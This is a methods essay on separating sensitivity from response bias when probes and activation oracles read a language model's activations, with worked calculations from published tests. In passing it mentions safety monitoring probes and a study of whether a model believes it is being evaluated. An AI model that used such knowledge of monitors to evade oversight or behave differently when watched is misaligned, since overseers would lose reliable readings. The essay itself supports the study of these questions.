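# Separating sensitivity from response bias in probe and oracle interpretability results

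## What probes and oracles report, and what signal detection theory adds

Several interpretability tools read a language model's internal state and report what it contains, for example that the model is flattering its user or that the statement it has just processed is false. Researchers commonly summarise such a tool by the share of cases it gets right. Suppose a tool answers "present" on 90% of the trials where a property is present, but also on 90% of the trials where it is absent. Its answers then give no information about whether the model has the property, and the 90% measures only how readily the tool answers "present". Signal detection theory, which grew out of statistical decision theory in the 1950s, has separate measures for this readiness, called response bias, and for the ability to tell the two states apart, called sensitivity. Psychologists developed much of the theory for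 people in experiments on seeing and hearing, but the mathematics also applies to observers that are not people.

### How the tools read a model

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes one vector of numbers for every token, and these vectors are the model's activations. Because each position can draw on the positions before it, a single token's activation may carry information about all the text before it. The target model is the model whose activations someone wants to read, and a readout is any procedure that turns those activations into a statement about the target model. The target model's own answer to a question is also a readout, because it computes the answer from its activations at the last position of the prompt.

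A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, that predicts a property from activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) traces linear probes to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio and describes the usual procedure. The experimenter collects texts with known labels (in this paper, whether a request to Google's model Gemini 2.5 Flash seeks help with a cyberattack), runs them through the target model and stores the activations x from one layer near the middle. Training then finds a weight vector w and a constant b such that the score w·x + b, averaged over the tokens, is high for one label and low for the other. Comparing the score with a threshold gives the probe's decision. The target model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no computation, and Google DeepMind has put probes into the version of Gemini that the public uses.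 The weights w determine the order in which the probe ranks the texts, while b and the threshold determine only how high in that order a text must be for the probe to report the property as present.

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions in words about activations inserted into it. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, start from a copy of the target model and fine-tune it with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. The oracle's prompt gives the number of the layer that the activations came from, then a row of placeholder tokens, then a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?". After the oracle's second layer, the procedure takes the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder and adds the target model's activation v, rescaled to the length of h:

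h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The remaining layers process the sum. Rescaling v keeps its direction but discards its length, so that activations from different layers have a comparable size when added. Earlier work had replaced h with v. Karvonen and colleagues tried this at the second layer, but switched to addition after the activations at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training.

Karvonen and colleagues train their oracle on about a million examples of three kinds. In about 600,000 of them, the oracle receives activations from a passage of web text or chat and must produce the tokens that came before or after. Another 336,000 are yes/no questions made from seven classification datasets, for example about the truth of a statement, the sentiment of a film review or the tense of a verb. The last 64,000 are questions about a system prompt, the standing instructions that give an assistant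 its role or tone. The activations come from layers at 25%, 50% and 75% of the target model's depth. After training, Karvonen and colleagues ask the oracle new questions and also apply it to fine-tuned versions of the target model whose activations were not in the training data. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) calls this mixture the standard recipe, improves the data and feeds in more layers at once. The original version remains in use, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses it to investigate whether a model believes it is being evaluated.

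An oracle answers in words, but each yes/no answer also depends on a number. Before a language model picks its next word, it computes a score, or logit, for every candidate. The logit margin is the score of "Yes" minus the score of "No", and it plays the same role for the oracle as w·x + b does for the probe. If the oracle picks the higher-scoring word, its threshold is a margin of zero.

### Two distributions and a threshold

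Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, introduces the theory with a walker on a foggy night who hears something like footsteps, sees a vague shape, and has to decide whether somebody is coming. The theory assumes that the evidence on any one occasion reduces to a single number. That number varies from occasion to occasion, even when the state of the world stays the same, and it tends to be larger when somebody is there. In the standard version it follows a normal distribution in both states, with the same standard deviation and different means. For a readout, the number is the probe's score or the oracle's logit margin, and much of its variation comes from the fact that no two texts are alike. The two distributions overlap, so every threshold produces some errors. An observer who answers "present" whenever the evidence exceeds the threshold can meet with four outcomes:

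| | Answer "present" | Answer "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Property present | hit | miss |
| Property absent | false alarm | correct rejection |

The hit rate H is the share of present cases that receive the answer "present", and the false-alarm rate F is the share of absent cases that receive it. Each row of the table adds up to 100%, so H and F contain everything there is to know about the four rates. (Medical statistics gives the name "sensitivity" to the hit rate alone. In signal detection theory the word means something else, as will appear in a moment, and confusing the two usages defeats the purpose of the analysis.)

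To get from the two rates back to the distributions one needs the function z. Write Φ(x) for the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. Then z is the inverse of Φ: z(q) is the point below which a proportion q of the distribution lies. So z(0.5) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. Now, if 84% of the present cases exceed the threshold, the threshold must lie one standard deviation below their mean, and in general it lies z(H) below the mean of the present cases. By the same reasoning it lies z(F) below the mean of the absent cases, where a negative value puts it above. Subtracting one from the other gives the distance between the two means, and averaging them gives the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint:

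d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

*Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) is a standard reference for these formulas. Sensitivity, written d′ and read "d-prime", is the distance between the two evidence distributions in standard deviations. The criterion, c, describes where the observer sets the threshold for answering "present". A positive c means that the observer is reluctant to answer "present", a negative c means that it does so readily, and c = 0 means that the threshold is exactly halfway between the distributions. Response bias is a departure of c from zero. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies the same definitions to language models deciding whether to act. A hit is acting when the model should, and a false alarm is acting when it should not.

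For the tool in the opening example, z(H) and z(F) are both 1.28, so d′ = 0 and c = −1.28, which means the tool has no sensitivity and a strong bias towards "present". In a less extreme example from Landy, an observer scores 47 hits on 60 signal trials and 21 false alarms on 60 trials without a signal, so H = 0.783, F = 0.35 and d′ = 0.784 + 0.385 = 1.17. The formula above gives c = −0.20, a slight bias towards "yes". Landy gives c as 0.385 because Landy measures the threshold from the mean of the no-signal distribution. Both conventions are common, and subtracting d′/2 from Landy's value gives the value used here.

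Accuracy mixes sensitivity with response bias. Suppose two readouts both have d′ = 2 and are tested on equal numbers of present and absent cases. The first has its threshold at the midpoint between the evidence distributions, which gives it a hit rate of 84%, a false-alarm rate of 16% and an accuracy of 84%. The second has c = 1, so it detects only half of the present cases, raises false alarms on 2% of the absent ones, and gets 74% right overall. The evidence distributions are equally far apart in both, but a reader who saw only the accuracies would conclude that the second readout extracts less from the activations. That reader would probably credit it with a d′ of about 1.3, the value that 74% accuracy implies for an unbiased observer.

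An experimenter who has the scores, not just the final answers, can move the threshold across the whole scale and plot the hit rate H against the false-alarm rate F at each setting. This gives the ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve. A readout with no sensitivity produces the diagonal, where H = F. Under the standard assumptions, each value of d′ has its own curve, which bulges further towards the upper left corner as d′ grows, and changing the criterion only moves the readout along its curve.

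The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation. It also has a direct meaning: it is the probability that a randomly chosen present case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen absent case. Landy proves this by cutting the area into thin horizontal strips, one for each threshold setting t. The height of a strip is the probability that a present case scores just at t. Its width is the correct-rejection rate there, which is to say the probability that an absent case scores below t. Adding up the products over all t gives the probability that the present case outscores the absent one. No step of the proof needs normal distributions. If the distributions are in fact normal with equal variances, the difference between the two scores has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, and therefore

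AUC = Φ(d′/√2)

A d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and a d′ of 2 to an AUC of 0.92. Unequal variances or small samples call for corrections to these estimates. An AUC below 0.5, or equivalently a negative d′, means that the readout ranks the cases in the wrong order, which a threshold shift cannot cause.

The same probability is the accuracy of an ideal observer in a two-alternative forced-choice task, where each trial presents one case with the signal and one without, and the observer picks the one with the signal. Landy points out that people frequently favour one of the two positions, although psychologists often call this design free of bias because "yes" is not a possible answer. A yes/no task is also easy to mistake for forced choice. The evaluation-awareness study gives the oracle activations from a single state and asks, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?"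 There are two answer words but only one case to judge, so the oracle still has a criterion, here between "evaluation" and "deployment". The study poses the question with the two words in either order and averages the logit differences. This cancels a preference for whichever word comes last, but it would not cancel a preference for the word "deployment" itself.

### Why a readout has a default answer

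A default answer may look like a defect of training. In many cases it is what successful training ought to produce. Let p be the share of present cases in the data, and measure the evidence x from the midpoint, so that the two means lie at −d′/2 and +d′/2. The ratio of the two normal curves at x is then exp(d′x). By Bayes' rule, "present" is the more probable state when this ratio exceeds the odds against presence, (1−p)/p. Taking logarithms gives the criterion that maximises accuracy:

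c = ln((1−p)/p) / d′

With equal classes the logarithm is zero and the best threshold is the midpoint. With p = 0.1 and d′ = 1 it is ln 9, or about 2.2, standard deviations above the midpoint. If a readout learns this threshold and is then tested on equal numbers of both classes, it will report only about 4.5% of the present cases, raise almost no false alarms, and score about 52%. A threshold at the midpoint would have scored 69% on the same evidence, but an experimenter who looked only at the 52% would say that the readout had failed.

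The table shows the accuracy-maximising criterion for p = 0.1 at several levels of sensitivity, with the consequences on a balanced test.

| d′ | AUC | c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Accuracy on balanced test | Accuracy if c were 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 4.39 | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 50% | 60% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 2.20 | 4.5% | 0.35% | 52% | 69% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 1.10 | 46% | 1.8% | 72% | 84% |
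| 3 | 0.98 | 0.73 | 78% | 1.3% | 88% | 93% |

Because d′ is in the denominator, weaker evidence makes the default more extreme. This is reasonable given how the readout is trained. At d′ = 1, the best possible threshold gets 90.1% of the training distribution right, against 90.0% for a readout that always answers "absent", so training gives very little reward for ever answering "present". Near-chance accuracy on a balanced test is therefore the weakest evidence against sensitivity when sensitivity is modest, which is when an experimenter most needs to know whether there is any.

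Classifiers behave in roughly this way. *Replica analysis of overfitting in generalized linear models* (2020) cites the finding that logistic regression, the usual method for training a probe, rarely predicts the minority class when class sizes differ greatly. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) credits Menon and colleagues with the result that one can correct a classifier for a change in class frequencies by adding the logarithm of the ratio of the frequencies to its scores. With two classes, this moves the threshold and leaves the classifier's direction unchanged. In simulations for *Transfer Learning for Linear Discriminant Analysis with a Shared Classification Signal* (2026), the number of positive training cases ranged from 30 to 170 out of 200 while the direction of a linear classifier stayed fixed. Test error rose clearly at the unbalanced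 extremes, and correcting only the intercept (the b of a probe) removed much of the rise. Part of the rise comes from estimating the intercept in many dimensions with few cases in one class, which the formula above leaves out, but this is still an error in the threshold.

Payoffs also move the criterion. Landy's general formula replaces ln((1−p)/p) with the sum of the logarithm of the class odds and the logarithm of a ratio of payoffs. A baggage screener has reason to raise few alarms because bombs are rare, but also reason to raise more because missing a bomb would be catastrophic. Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold of their Gemini probes by minimising a weighted sum of error rates that gives the most weight to false alarms on harmless requests. The hit rate of such a probe depends on this choice of threshold as well as on what the activations contain.

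An oracle's default is harder to explain. Bauer and colleagues report that oracles built on Qwen, a family of open-weight models, frequently answer "No" whatever the question. Label frequency in training does not alone account for this, at least in oracles that follow Karvonen and colleagues' recipe, because they roughly balanced "Yes" and "No" answers in each classification task. An oracle may inherit its default from the language model it is built on. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, gave five models the same legal classification questions in several wordings. Replacing a neutral choice between two labels with an English yes/no question raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by between 31% and 203%, depending on the model. When Braun asked whether the model disagreed, so that "no" implied the opposite judgment, "no" still gained in four of the five.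 German and Polish questions showed no clear pattern, and all the texts were legal ones, so the size of the effect may not carry over to questions about activations. The English results do show that a model can lean towards one answer word before it is trained as an oracle.

This bias is part of what may be called the decoder's prior, the answer the readout would give without the activations, based on frequencies in its training data or its own knowledge. An oracle relies on this prior even more because it is not trained to express uncertainty. Karvonen and colleagues observe that the oracle often answers even when its confidence is low.

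Prompt wording can also shift a trained language model's criterion. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) told models in the prompt what share of the texts belonged to one class, and the models shifted their log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of one answer against the other) by varying amounts. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title by counting the refusal of an unsafe request as a hit and the refusal of a safe one as a false alarm. Neither result shows that models follow the formula exactly. Landy describes a long series of experiments in which people moved their criterion in the right direction, but not as far as the formula prescribes. Laubrock's base models, which had only been pretrained, also moved too little, whereas most of the versions further trained as assistants moved too far. The formula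 predicts which way a change in class frequency should push a readout, but the size of the shift has to be measured.

### What the two numbers leave open

A decoding result therefore raises three separate questions. The first is whether the readout discriminates between the two states, which d′ or the AUC measures. The second is where its threshold lies, which the criterion measures. An experimenter can often move this threshold without retraining anything. The third is what information the readout uses to discriminate. H and F do not identify that information, because signal detection theory treats the evidence as a single number and makes no assumption about where it comes from.

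In Laubrock's main experiment, models judged whether German texts came from a human or an AI. Linear probes on the models' activations separated the two classes well, but the models' own answers did not. Those answers often ranked the texts in the wrong order, so a badly placed threshold can't fully explain the poor performance. Simple classifiers that saw only short sequences of words, and no activations, also separated the classes well. The probes' high sensitivity could therefore come from wording that anyone could count in the text itself. An oracle could also reconstruct the input text from the activations and answer from that, which researchers call text inversion, or answer from general knowledge it had before it received any activations. In either case, d′ could be large and correctly computed, but the experimenter would have learned nothing about the target model beyond what the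 text already showed.

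## Computing sensitivity and bias from a published decoding rate

A reader can often calculate d′ and c from a paper that reports only percentages. The reader finds the trials on which the property was absent, rebuilds the 2 × 2 table, calculates d′ and c from it, and adds an interval. The arithmetic takes a minute, but it can't be done without the absent trials. The interval is worth adding because it often changes the conclusion.

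### Finding the absent trials

A hit rate alone is not enough to compute sensitivity or the criterion, because both formulas also need the false-alarm rate, F. If a paper reports only that an oracle detected a property in 78% of the cases that had it, d′ could be 3.1, 0 or −0.9, depending on whether the oracle also answered "present" in 1%, 78% or 95% of the cases without the property. A low hit rate is no more informative, since an oracle that detects 5% of the present cases and raises false alarms on 0.1% of the absent ones has a d′ of about 1.4.

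Sometimes the false-alarm rate is in the paper under another name. Let p again be the share of present cases in the test. Accuracy equals pH + (1 − p)(1 − F), so a reader who knows the accuracy, H and p can solve for F. Precision, the share of "present" answers that were correct, serves equally well:

F = pH(1 − precision) / [(1 − p) · precision]

If a paper reports only accuracy on a balanced test, readers can calculate H − F but not H or F. For a given H − F, d′ is smallest when the threshold is at the midpoint between the two distributions. Under the standard assumptions, an accuracy A above 50% therefore implies a d′ of at least 2z(A), with no upper limit.

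The choice of absent trials also determines what d′ measures. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tests oracles on models that hold a secret word, and includes prompts unrelated to the word, such as "What is 15 times 27?". An oracle that still names the word on these prompts must be relying on its prior or making things up, so they provide a false-alarm rate. But they also differ from the other prompts in topic, and an oracle could produce few false alarms just by detecting that the text is arithmetic. Ideally, absent trials differ from present trials only in whether the property is present.

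### The missing-information test

Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda came close to that ideal in *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (2026). They tested whether an oracle can detect that the target model, Qwen3 32B, lacks information it needs for a problem. They wrote 25 pairs of problems, each with a complete and an incomplete version. In one pair, the complete version gives the length and width of a swimming pool, 25 m and 10 m, and the incomplete version gives only its floor area, 250 m². The target model reasoned through both versions in writing. The researchers took 54 short stretches of neutral text from this reasoning, such as "That means we only need to", which occur naturally in work on either version and don't reveal which one the model had received. The oracle had to judge from the activations whether the model was missing information.

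The experiment had three conditions. In condition A, the model had the complete problem and reasoned naturally. In condition B, it had the incomplete problem and reasoned naturally, with visible confusion throughout. In condition C, it had the incomplete problem, but at the point where the oracle read the activations, the experimenters spliced in the exact tokens from condition A. The oracle therefore read activations from the same tokens in A and C, but the model had different information about the problem in each.

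The study gives the rate of "missing information" answers as 59% in A, 78% in B and 57% in C. Before converting such rates, it is worth checking that they fit a plausible number of trials. With one trial for each of the 25 pairs, every rate would be a multiple of 4%, and none of the three is. With 54 trials they fit:

| Condition | "Missing information" | Any other answer | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
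| A: complete problem | 32 | 22 | 59.3% |
| B: incomplete problem | 42 | 12 | 77.8% |
| C: incomplete problem, tokens from A | 31 | 23 | 57.4% |

These counts are consistent with another published figure. The oracle gave the same classification in A and C on 53 of the 54 segments, and the one changed answer accounts for the drop from 32 to 31.

The natural contrast takes B as the present cases and A as the absent ones. With H = 42/54 and F = 32/54,

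d′ = 0.76 − 0.23 = 0.53

c = −½ (0.76 + 0.23) = −0.50

(The rounded percentages give a d′ of 0.54.) This oracle separates the two kinds of problem by only about half a standard deviation, and it is clearly biased towards answering "missing information". A reader who saw only the 78% would overestimate how well it tells them apart.

The forced-token contrast keeps A as the absent cases and uses C as the present ones. This gives H = 31/54 and d′ = 0.187 − 0.234 = −0.05, so the small sensitivity found in the natural contrast disappears. B and C use the same incomplete problems but differ in the words at the point of reading. They are 0.58 apart, slightly more than B and A. The oracle's answers therefore followed the words, and there is no sign that they followed the model's information about the problem.

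The same oracle answered the same question in both contrasts, and its threshold lies 0.23 standard deviations below the mean of the complete problems (the absent cases) in each. In the forced-token contrast c changes to −0.21 because c is measured from the midpoint between the absent and present means, and the present mean has moved. The change in c therefore doesn't reflect a change of bias. When contrasts share their absent trials, it is safer to compare thresholds using Landy's convention, which measures them from the mean of the absent cases.

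The model's activations at such neutral words may not contain the information that something is missing, in which case no readout could find it. A probe trained to separate A from C on the same activations would test this. The oracle's logit margin may also have shifted a little on every segment without crossing the threshold, which would leave the answers unchanged. The study reports AUC values for its sycophancy test, but only answer rates for this one. Bauer and colleagues have since adapted the test for AObench, their benchmark for activation oracles, using questions on which the model lacks a key piece of information but does not recognise the gap. This should remove the visible confusion that may have helped the oracle in condition B.

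Jakkli and colleagues also checked whether the oracle could name what was missing. It did so in 0 of 54 cases (the study's opening summary gives 1 of 54). A "hit" in the table therefore means only that the oracle answered "missing information" when something was missing. The answer may not have been based on what was actually missing, and it could not have been in the 32 such answers in condition A, where nothing was missing.

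### The interval around d′

With 54 trials of each kind, a d′ of 0.53 could be a matter of luck. Miller (1996), in *The sampling distribution of d′*, gives the usual approximation, which goes back to Gourevitch and Galanter. The variance of z(q) for a rate q observed on N trials is

var z(q) = q(1 − q) / (N φ²)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z(q). The variance of d′ is the sum of the variances of z(H) and z(F). For the natural contrast these are 0.036 and 0.030, so the standard error is √0.066 = 0.26 and the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 1.03. The standard error of c is half that of d′, or 0.13, and its interval runs from −0.75 to −0.25. On this reckoning the response bias is a good deal better established than the sensitivity.

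Miller computed the exact distribution of d′ and found the interval quite accurate from about 50 to 100 trials per condition. With 64 trials of each kind and a true d′ of 0.5, the exact variance is 0.0516 and the approximation gives 0.0502. With fewer trials, the estimate of d′ is biased by an amount that depends on the number of trials. Miller simulated comparisons between two groups of observers with identical sensitivity, one tested on 20 trials of each kind and the other on 80. The group with fewer trials came out significantly more sensitive in 8.8% of the experiments, compared with a normal error rate of 2.5%. Comparisons between two readouts should therefore use the same number of trials for each, or many trials for both.

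The formula also assumes that trials are independent, and here they are not. The 54 segments come from 25 pairs of problems, a little over two per pair. Segments from the same problem share its topic, its numbers and the model's line of reasoning. If something about the swimming pool inclines the oracle to answer "missing information", it will probably do so at every segment about the pool, and the second answer adds little to the first. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites Kish's formula for the resulting loss. With n trials per group and a correlation of ρ between trials in the same group, the variance grows by a factor called the design effect:

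design effect = 1 + ρ(n − 1)

The published rates don't show how strongly the oracle's answers to the same problem are correlated, so a reader can only try several values for the correlation. With n = 2.16, a correlation of 0.1 is enough to lower the bottom of the interval for d′ to zero. A correlation of 0.5 gives an interval from −0.10 to 1.16, and a correlation of 1, where each problem counts as a single observation, gives −0.21 to 1.27. The natural contrast is therefore weak evidence that the oracle had any sensitivity, regardless of what the forced tokens show.

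A second dependence works in the other direction. The same problems appear in every condition, so whatever makes a problem likely to attract the answer "missing information" raises both H and F and partly cancels in d′. The forced-token contrast is the extreme case. Treating its two rates as independent gives a standard error of 0.24, which would allow a d′ as high as 0.4. But only one of the 54 answers changed. If the segments are independent, a 95% interval for the share of answers that change extends to about 10%, which would amount to a d′ of about 0.25 even if all the changes went in the same direction. The 53 matching answers therefore rule out effects that the percentages alone, 59% and 57%, would allow.

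Resampling whole groups deals with both kinds of dependence at once. Laubrock did this with texts grouped by source. For the missing-information test, one would draw 25 problem pairs at random with replacement, keep every segment and condition of each pair drawn, and recalculate the table and d′. After one or two thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the d′ values form the interval. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes this kind of bootstrap. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for the clustered standard error of an average score, which is simpler if one only needs accuracy.

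Even so, 25 groups is below the conventional minimum of about 50 that *GYROval* cites for clustered standard errors. With fewer groups, the standard errors tend to be too small. Based on simulations of small tests with clustered questions, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) favours a Bayesian model that explicitly represents the clusters over intervals based on a normal approximation.

Repeated runs can also inflate the trial count. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* reports roughly 300 sets of activations per condition, from running each prompt with three random seeds. In one condition the model's response is fixed, so the three sets for each prompt are identical copies, stored to match the counts in the other conditions. Treating those 300 sets as independent trials would make the standard error too small by a factor of √3. The proper unit there is the prompt, which gives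 about a hundred trials.

### Rates of 0 and 1

If a readout detects every present case or raises no false alarms, z is infinite, so d′ has no finite value. The most common remedy is the log-linear correction, which adds half a trial to each of the table's four cells. The hit rate becomes (hits + 0.5)/(present trials + 1), and the false-alarm rate becomes (false alarms + 0.5)/(absent trials + 1). In the missing-information test, the correction lowers d′ from 0.53 to 0.52. The older 1/(2N) rule changes only rates of 0 and 1, replacing them with 1/(2N) and 1 − 1/(2N).

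*Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) compared the two rules in simulations with 20 to 400 trials. The log-linear rule was usually less biased, and its errors were always underestimates, whereas the 1/(2N) rule could err in either direction. *The optimal correction for estimating extreme discriminability* (Brown and White) calculated the effects of a range of corrections and recommends adding between 0.25 and 0.5 to every count, a range that includes the log-linear rule. Analysts should apply the log-linear rule to all the conditions they compare, not only those with an extreme rate.

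No correction can recover information missing from the trials, which matters particularly for readouts with a default answer. Hautus simulated an observer with a true d′ of 1 who answered "present" on 95% of the absent trials. In experiments of 100 trials, the 1/(2N) rule gave an average d′ estimate of 0.56. By symmetry, the estimate would also be too low for an oracle that nearly always answers "No". A strong default thus makes the sensitivity estimate noisier and too low on average, although the population value of d′ does not depend on the criterion. *Assessing the distortions introduced when calculating d′* (Chen, Daly and colleagues, 2024) finds that the number of trials and task difficulty also distort the estimate.

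After the log-linear correction, a perfect score gives a d′ that depends only on the number of trials. With 20 hits in 20 trials and no false alarms in 20, d′ is 3.96. With 100 hits in 100 and no false alarms in 100, it is 5.16. Laubrock caps the AUC for a similar reason, which limits d′ to 3.64 for 100 pairs of statements, and notes that differences near the maximum are compressed. Such values should be reported with a note that the readout was at ceiling.

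A readout with no false alarms in n trials can still have a false-alarm rate above zero. If the true rate is F, the chance of seeing none is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for F gives an upper 95% limit of roughly 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons who have had no adverse events in a series of operations, for n above 30. For a readout with 10 hits in 50 present trials and no false alarms in 50 absent ones, the log-linear correction gives a d′ of 1.5. But the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6%, and with a hit rate of 20% this would make d′ only 0.7.

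The rule also applies to the 0 of 54 correct identifications in the missing-information test. The oracle's true success rate is low, but it could be as high as 5.6%, or about 11% if only the 25 problems count as independent trials.

### When d′ itself moves with the threshold

So far the two evidence distributions have had the same standard deviation. If they do not, d′ depends on the threshold, which is the very thing it was meant to avoid. The easiest way to see this is to plot z(H) against z(F) over all thresholds, which gives the z-ROC. Moving the threshold by one standard deviation of the absent distribution moves it by s standard deviations of the present distribution, where s is the standard deviation of the absent cases divided by that of the present ones. With normal distributions the z-ROC is therefore a straight line:

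z(H) = a + s · z(F)

When s = 1, z(H) − z(F) equals a at every threshold, so d′ is a fixed property of the readout. Suppose instead that the line has a = 1 and s = 0.6, which means the present cases vary more than the absent cases. At F = 0.50, the hit rate is 0.84 and d′ is 1.0. At F = 0.02, the hit rate is 0.41 and d′ is 1.8. An analyst who saw these two points in separate papers would conclude that the second readout was nearly twice as sensitive, though both points come from the same readout at different thresholds.

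The remedy is d_a, which divides the distance between the means by a kind of average of the two standard deviations (the root of their mean square):

d_a = √(2/(1 + s²)) · [z(H) − s · z(F)]

d_a equals d′ when s = 1. On the example line, d_a is 1.21 at both points, and the AUC, Φ(d_a/√2), is 0.80. The factor s multiplies z(F). *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) prints the formula with s multiplying z(H) instead, which would give 0.73 at one of the two points and 2.32 at the other.

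Estimating s requires several points on the curve, and therefore scores or confidence ratings. A paper that reports a single pair of rates does not supply these, but a reader can try a range of values for s. For the natural contrast of the missing-information test, d_a is 0.76 if s is 0.6 and 0.42 if s is 1.25. This difference is smaller than the uncertainty from having 54 trials, so unequal variances are not the main concern there.

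The variances of signal and noise might well be unequal elsewhere. Cacioli treated three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as observers of their own answers to factual questions, in 168,000 trials. Correct answers counted as signal and incorrect ones as noise, and the evidence was the average log-probability of the words in an answer. The z-ROC slope was below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature, which means that the evidence varied more for correct answers than for incorrect ones. The slope ranged from 0.54 to 0.84 at the standard temperature of 1 and fell as low as 0.52 at lower temperatures. The two models trained to follow instructions had lower slopes than the third.

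It is unclear how far this carries over to probes and oracles, because the evidence here was confidence in an answer, not a readout of activations. There are also signs that the distributions were not normal. When Cacioli fitted the ratio of standard deviations directly, the base model's ratio on one dataset was 1.17, but its z-ROC slope was 0.78, and these estimates imply different answers about which distribution is wider. A manual check also showed that the scoring had marked about 30% of correct answers as wrong, which mixes signal trials into the noise. It isn't safe to assume that a language model's slope is 1, or that 0.6 holds for all models.

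Unequal variances can be mistaken for a different quantity. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) scored several language models on a standard index of how efficiently an observer judges its own correctness. The index ranked the models in nearly the same order as their z-ROC slopes did, with a rank correlation of 0.95, and the paper concludes that the index does not measure efficiency in this setting.

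The best evidence that the problem matters in practice comes from research on human memory. In *Stop using d′ and start using da*, Levi, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein had 960 people study lists of words and then judge, on a six-point confidence scale, whether test words were old or new. They told people to aim for 30% "old" answers on one test and 70% on the other, although half the words were old in both. The instructions moved the criterion, and ROC curves confirmed that sensitivity stayed the same. The average z-ROC slope was 0.80.

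Levi and colleagues then randomly divided the participants into experiments of various sizes thousands of times, and counted how often a standard test showed a difference in sensitivity that did not exist. With a valid measure, this should happen about 5% of the time.

| Participants per experiment | d_a | d′ | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 4.7% | 12.8% | 14.3% |
| 48 | 6.1% | 23.7% | 27.0% |
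| 96 | 8.9% | 45.4% | 51.8% |
| 192 | 14.6% | 79.0% | 85.5% |

The hit rate alone produced a false difference in every experiment. The other measures produce false differences more often as the sample grows, because a small systematic distortion is easier to detect in a larger sample. This affects even d_a, since each person's slope is only an estimate. Large samples are easy to collect from language models, and an experimenter who runs ten thousand trials can obtain a highly significant difference in d′ between two prompts that differ only in their effect on the model's threshold.

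### What each measure assumes

The next table applies the usual measures to the z-ROC with a = 1 and s = 0.6, at three thresholds. The readout's evidence is the same in every column.

| Measure | F = 0.50, H = 0.84 | F = 0.16, H = 0.66 | F = 0.02, H = 0.41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 10% of cases present | 53% | 82% | 92% |
| Balanced accuracy | 67% | 75% | 69% |
| Hit rate minus false-alarm rate | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
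| d′ | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.82 |
| d_a | 1.21 | 1.21 | 1.21 |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Accuracy is the right measure if the test has the same mix of classes as the intended use, both kinds of error are equally bad, and the threshold will not change. Otherwise it can easily be misleading. For example, Laubrock's collection of chat messages contained 239 by an AI and 61 by people, so a judge who always answered "AI" would be right on 80% of them.

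Balanced accuracy, the average of the hit rate and the correct-rejection rate, does not depend on the class mix, but it does depend on the threshold. The difference H − F is twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so it contains the same information. It would be independent of the threshold only if lowering the threshold always raised H and F by the same amount, which would make the ROC a straight line parallel to the diagonal. This happens when the evidence distributions are rectangular and equally wide, or when an observer recognises the same share of present and absent cases with certainty and guesses on the rest. Normal distributions give a curved ROC, so a readout with a strong default has a small H − F however good its evidence is.

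The measure d′ corrects for this curvature, assuming normal distributions with equal variances. It requires only one pair of rates, and for many published results it is the best measure a reader can compute. It is most reliable for comparing readouts with similar false-alarm rates, because unequal variances then cause similar errors in both. It is unreliable when one readout has a false-alarm rate of 50% and the other has a rate of 2%.

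When a paper reports rates averaged over many prompt wordings, the d′ calculated from them may be lower than the readout's d′ with any single wording. Suppose an oracle has a d′ of 2 with each of two prompts, but c is 1 with one prompt and −1 with the other. The hit rate averages 74% and the false-alarm rate 26%, which gives a d′ of only 1.3. Calculating d′ for each prompt before averaging avoids this problem.

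Computing the AUC requires the scores but no assumption about the shape of the distributions. If there are only a few confidence levels, the AUC also depends on the criterion. The analyst joins a handful of points with straight lines, and the area these lines cut off depends on where the criterion places the points. Levi and colleagues cite their own work in which the AUC of rating data was not independent of bias.

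Under the normal model d_a should equal √2 · z(AUC), so each can be used to check the other. For one of Cacioli's models at the lowest temperature, the AUC was 0.62, which corresponds to a d_a of 0.43, but the reported d_a was 1.86, with an interval extending up to 4.55. Cacioli attributes the wide interval to nearly empty score bins. Neither number is safe to quote when they disagree this much.

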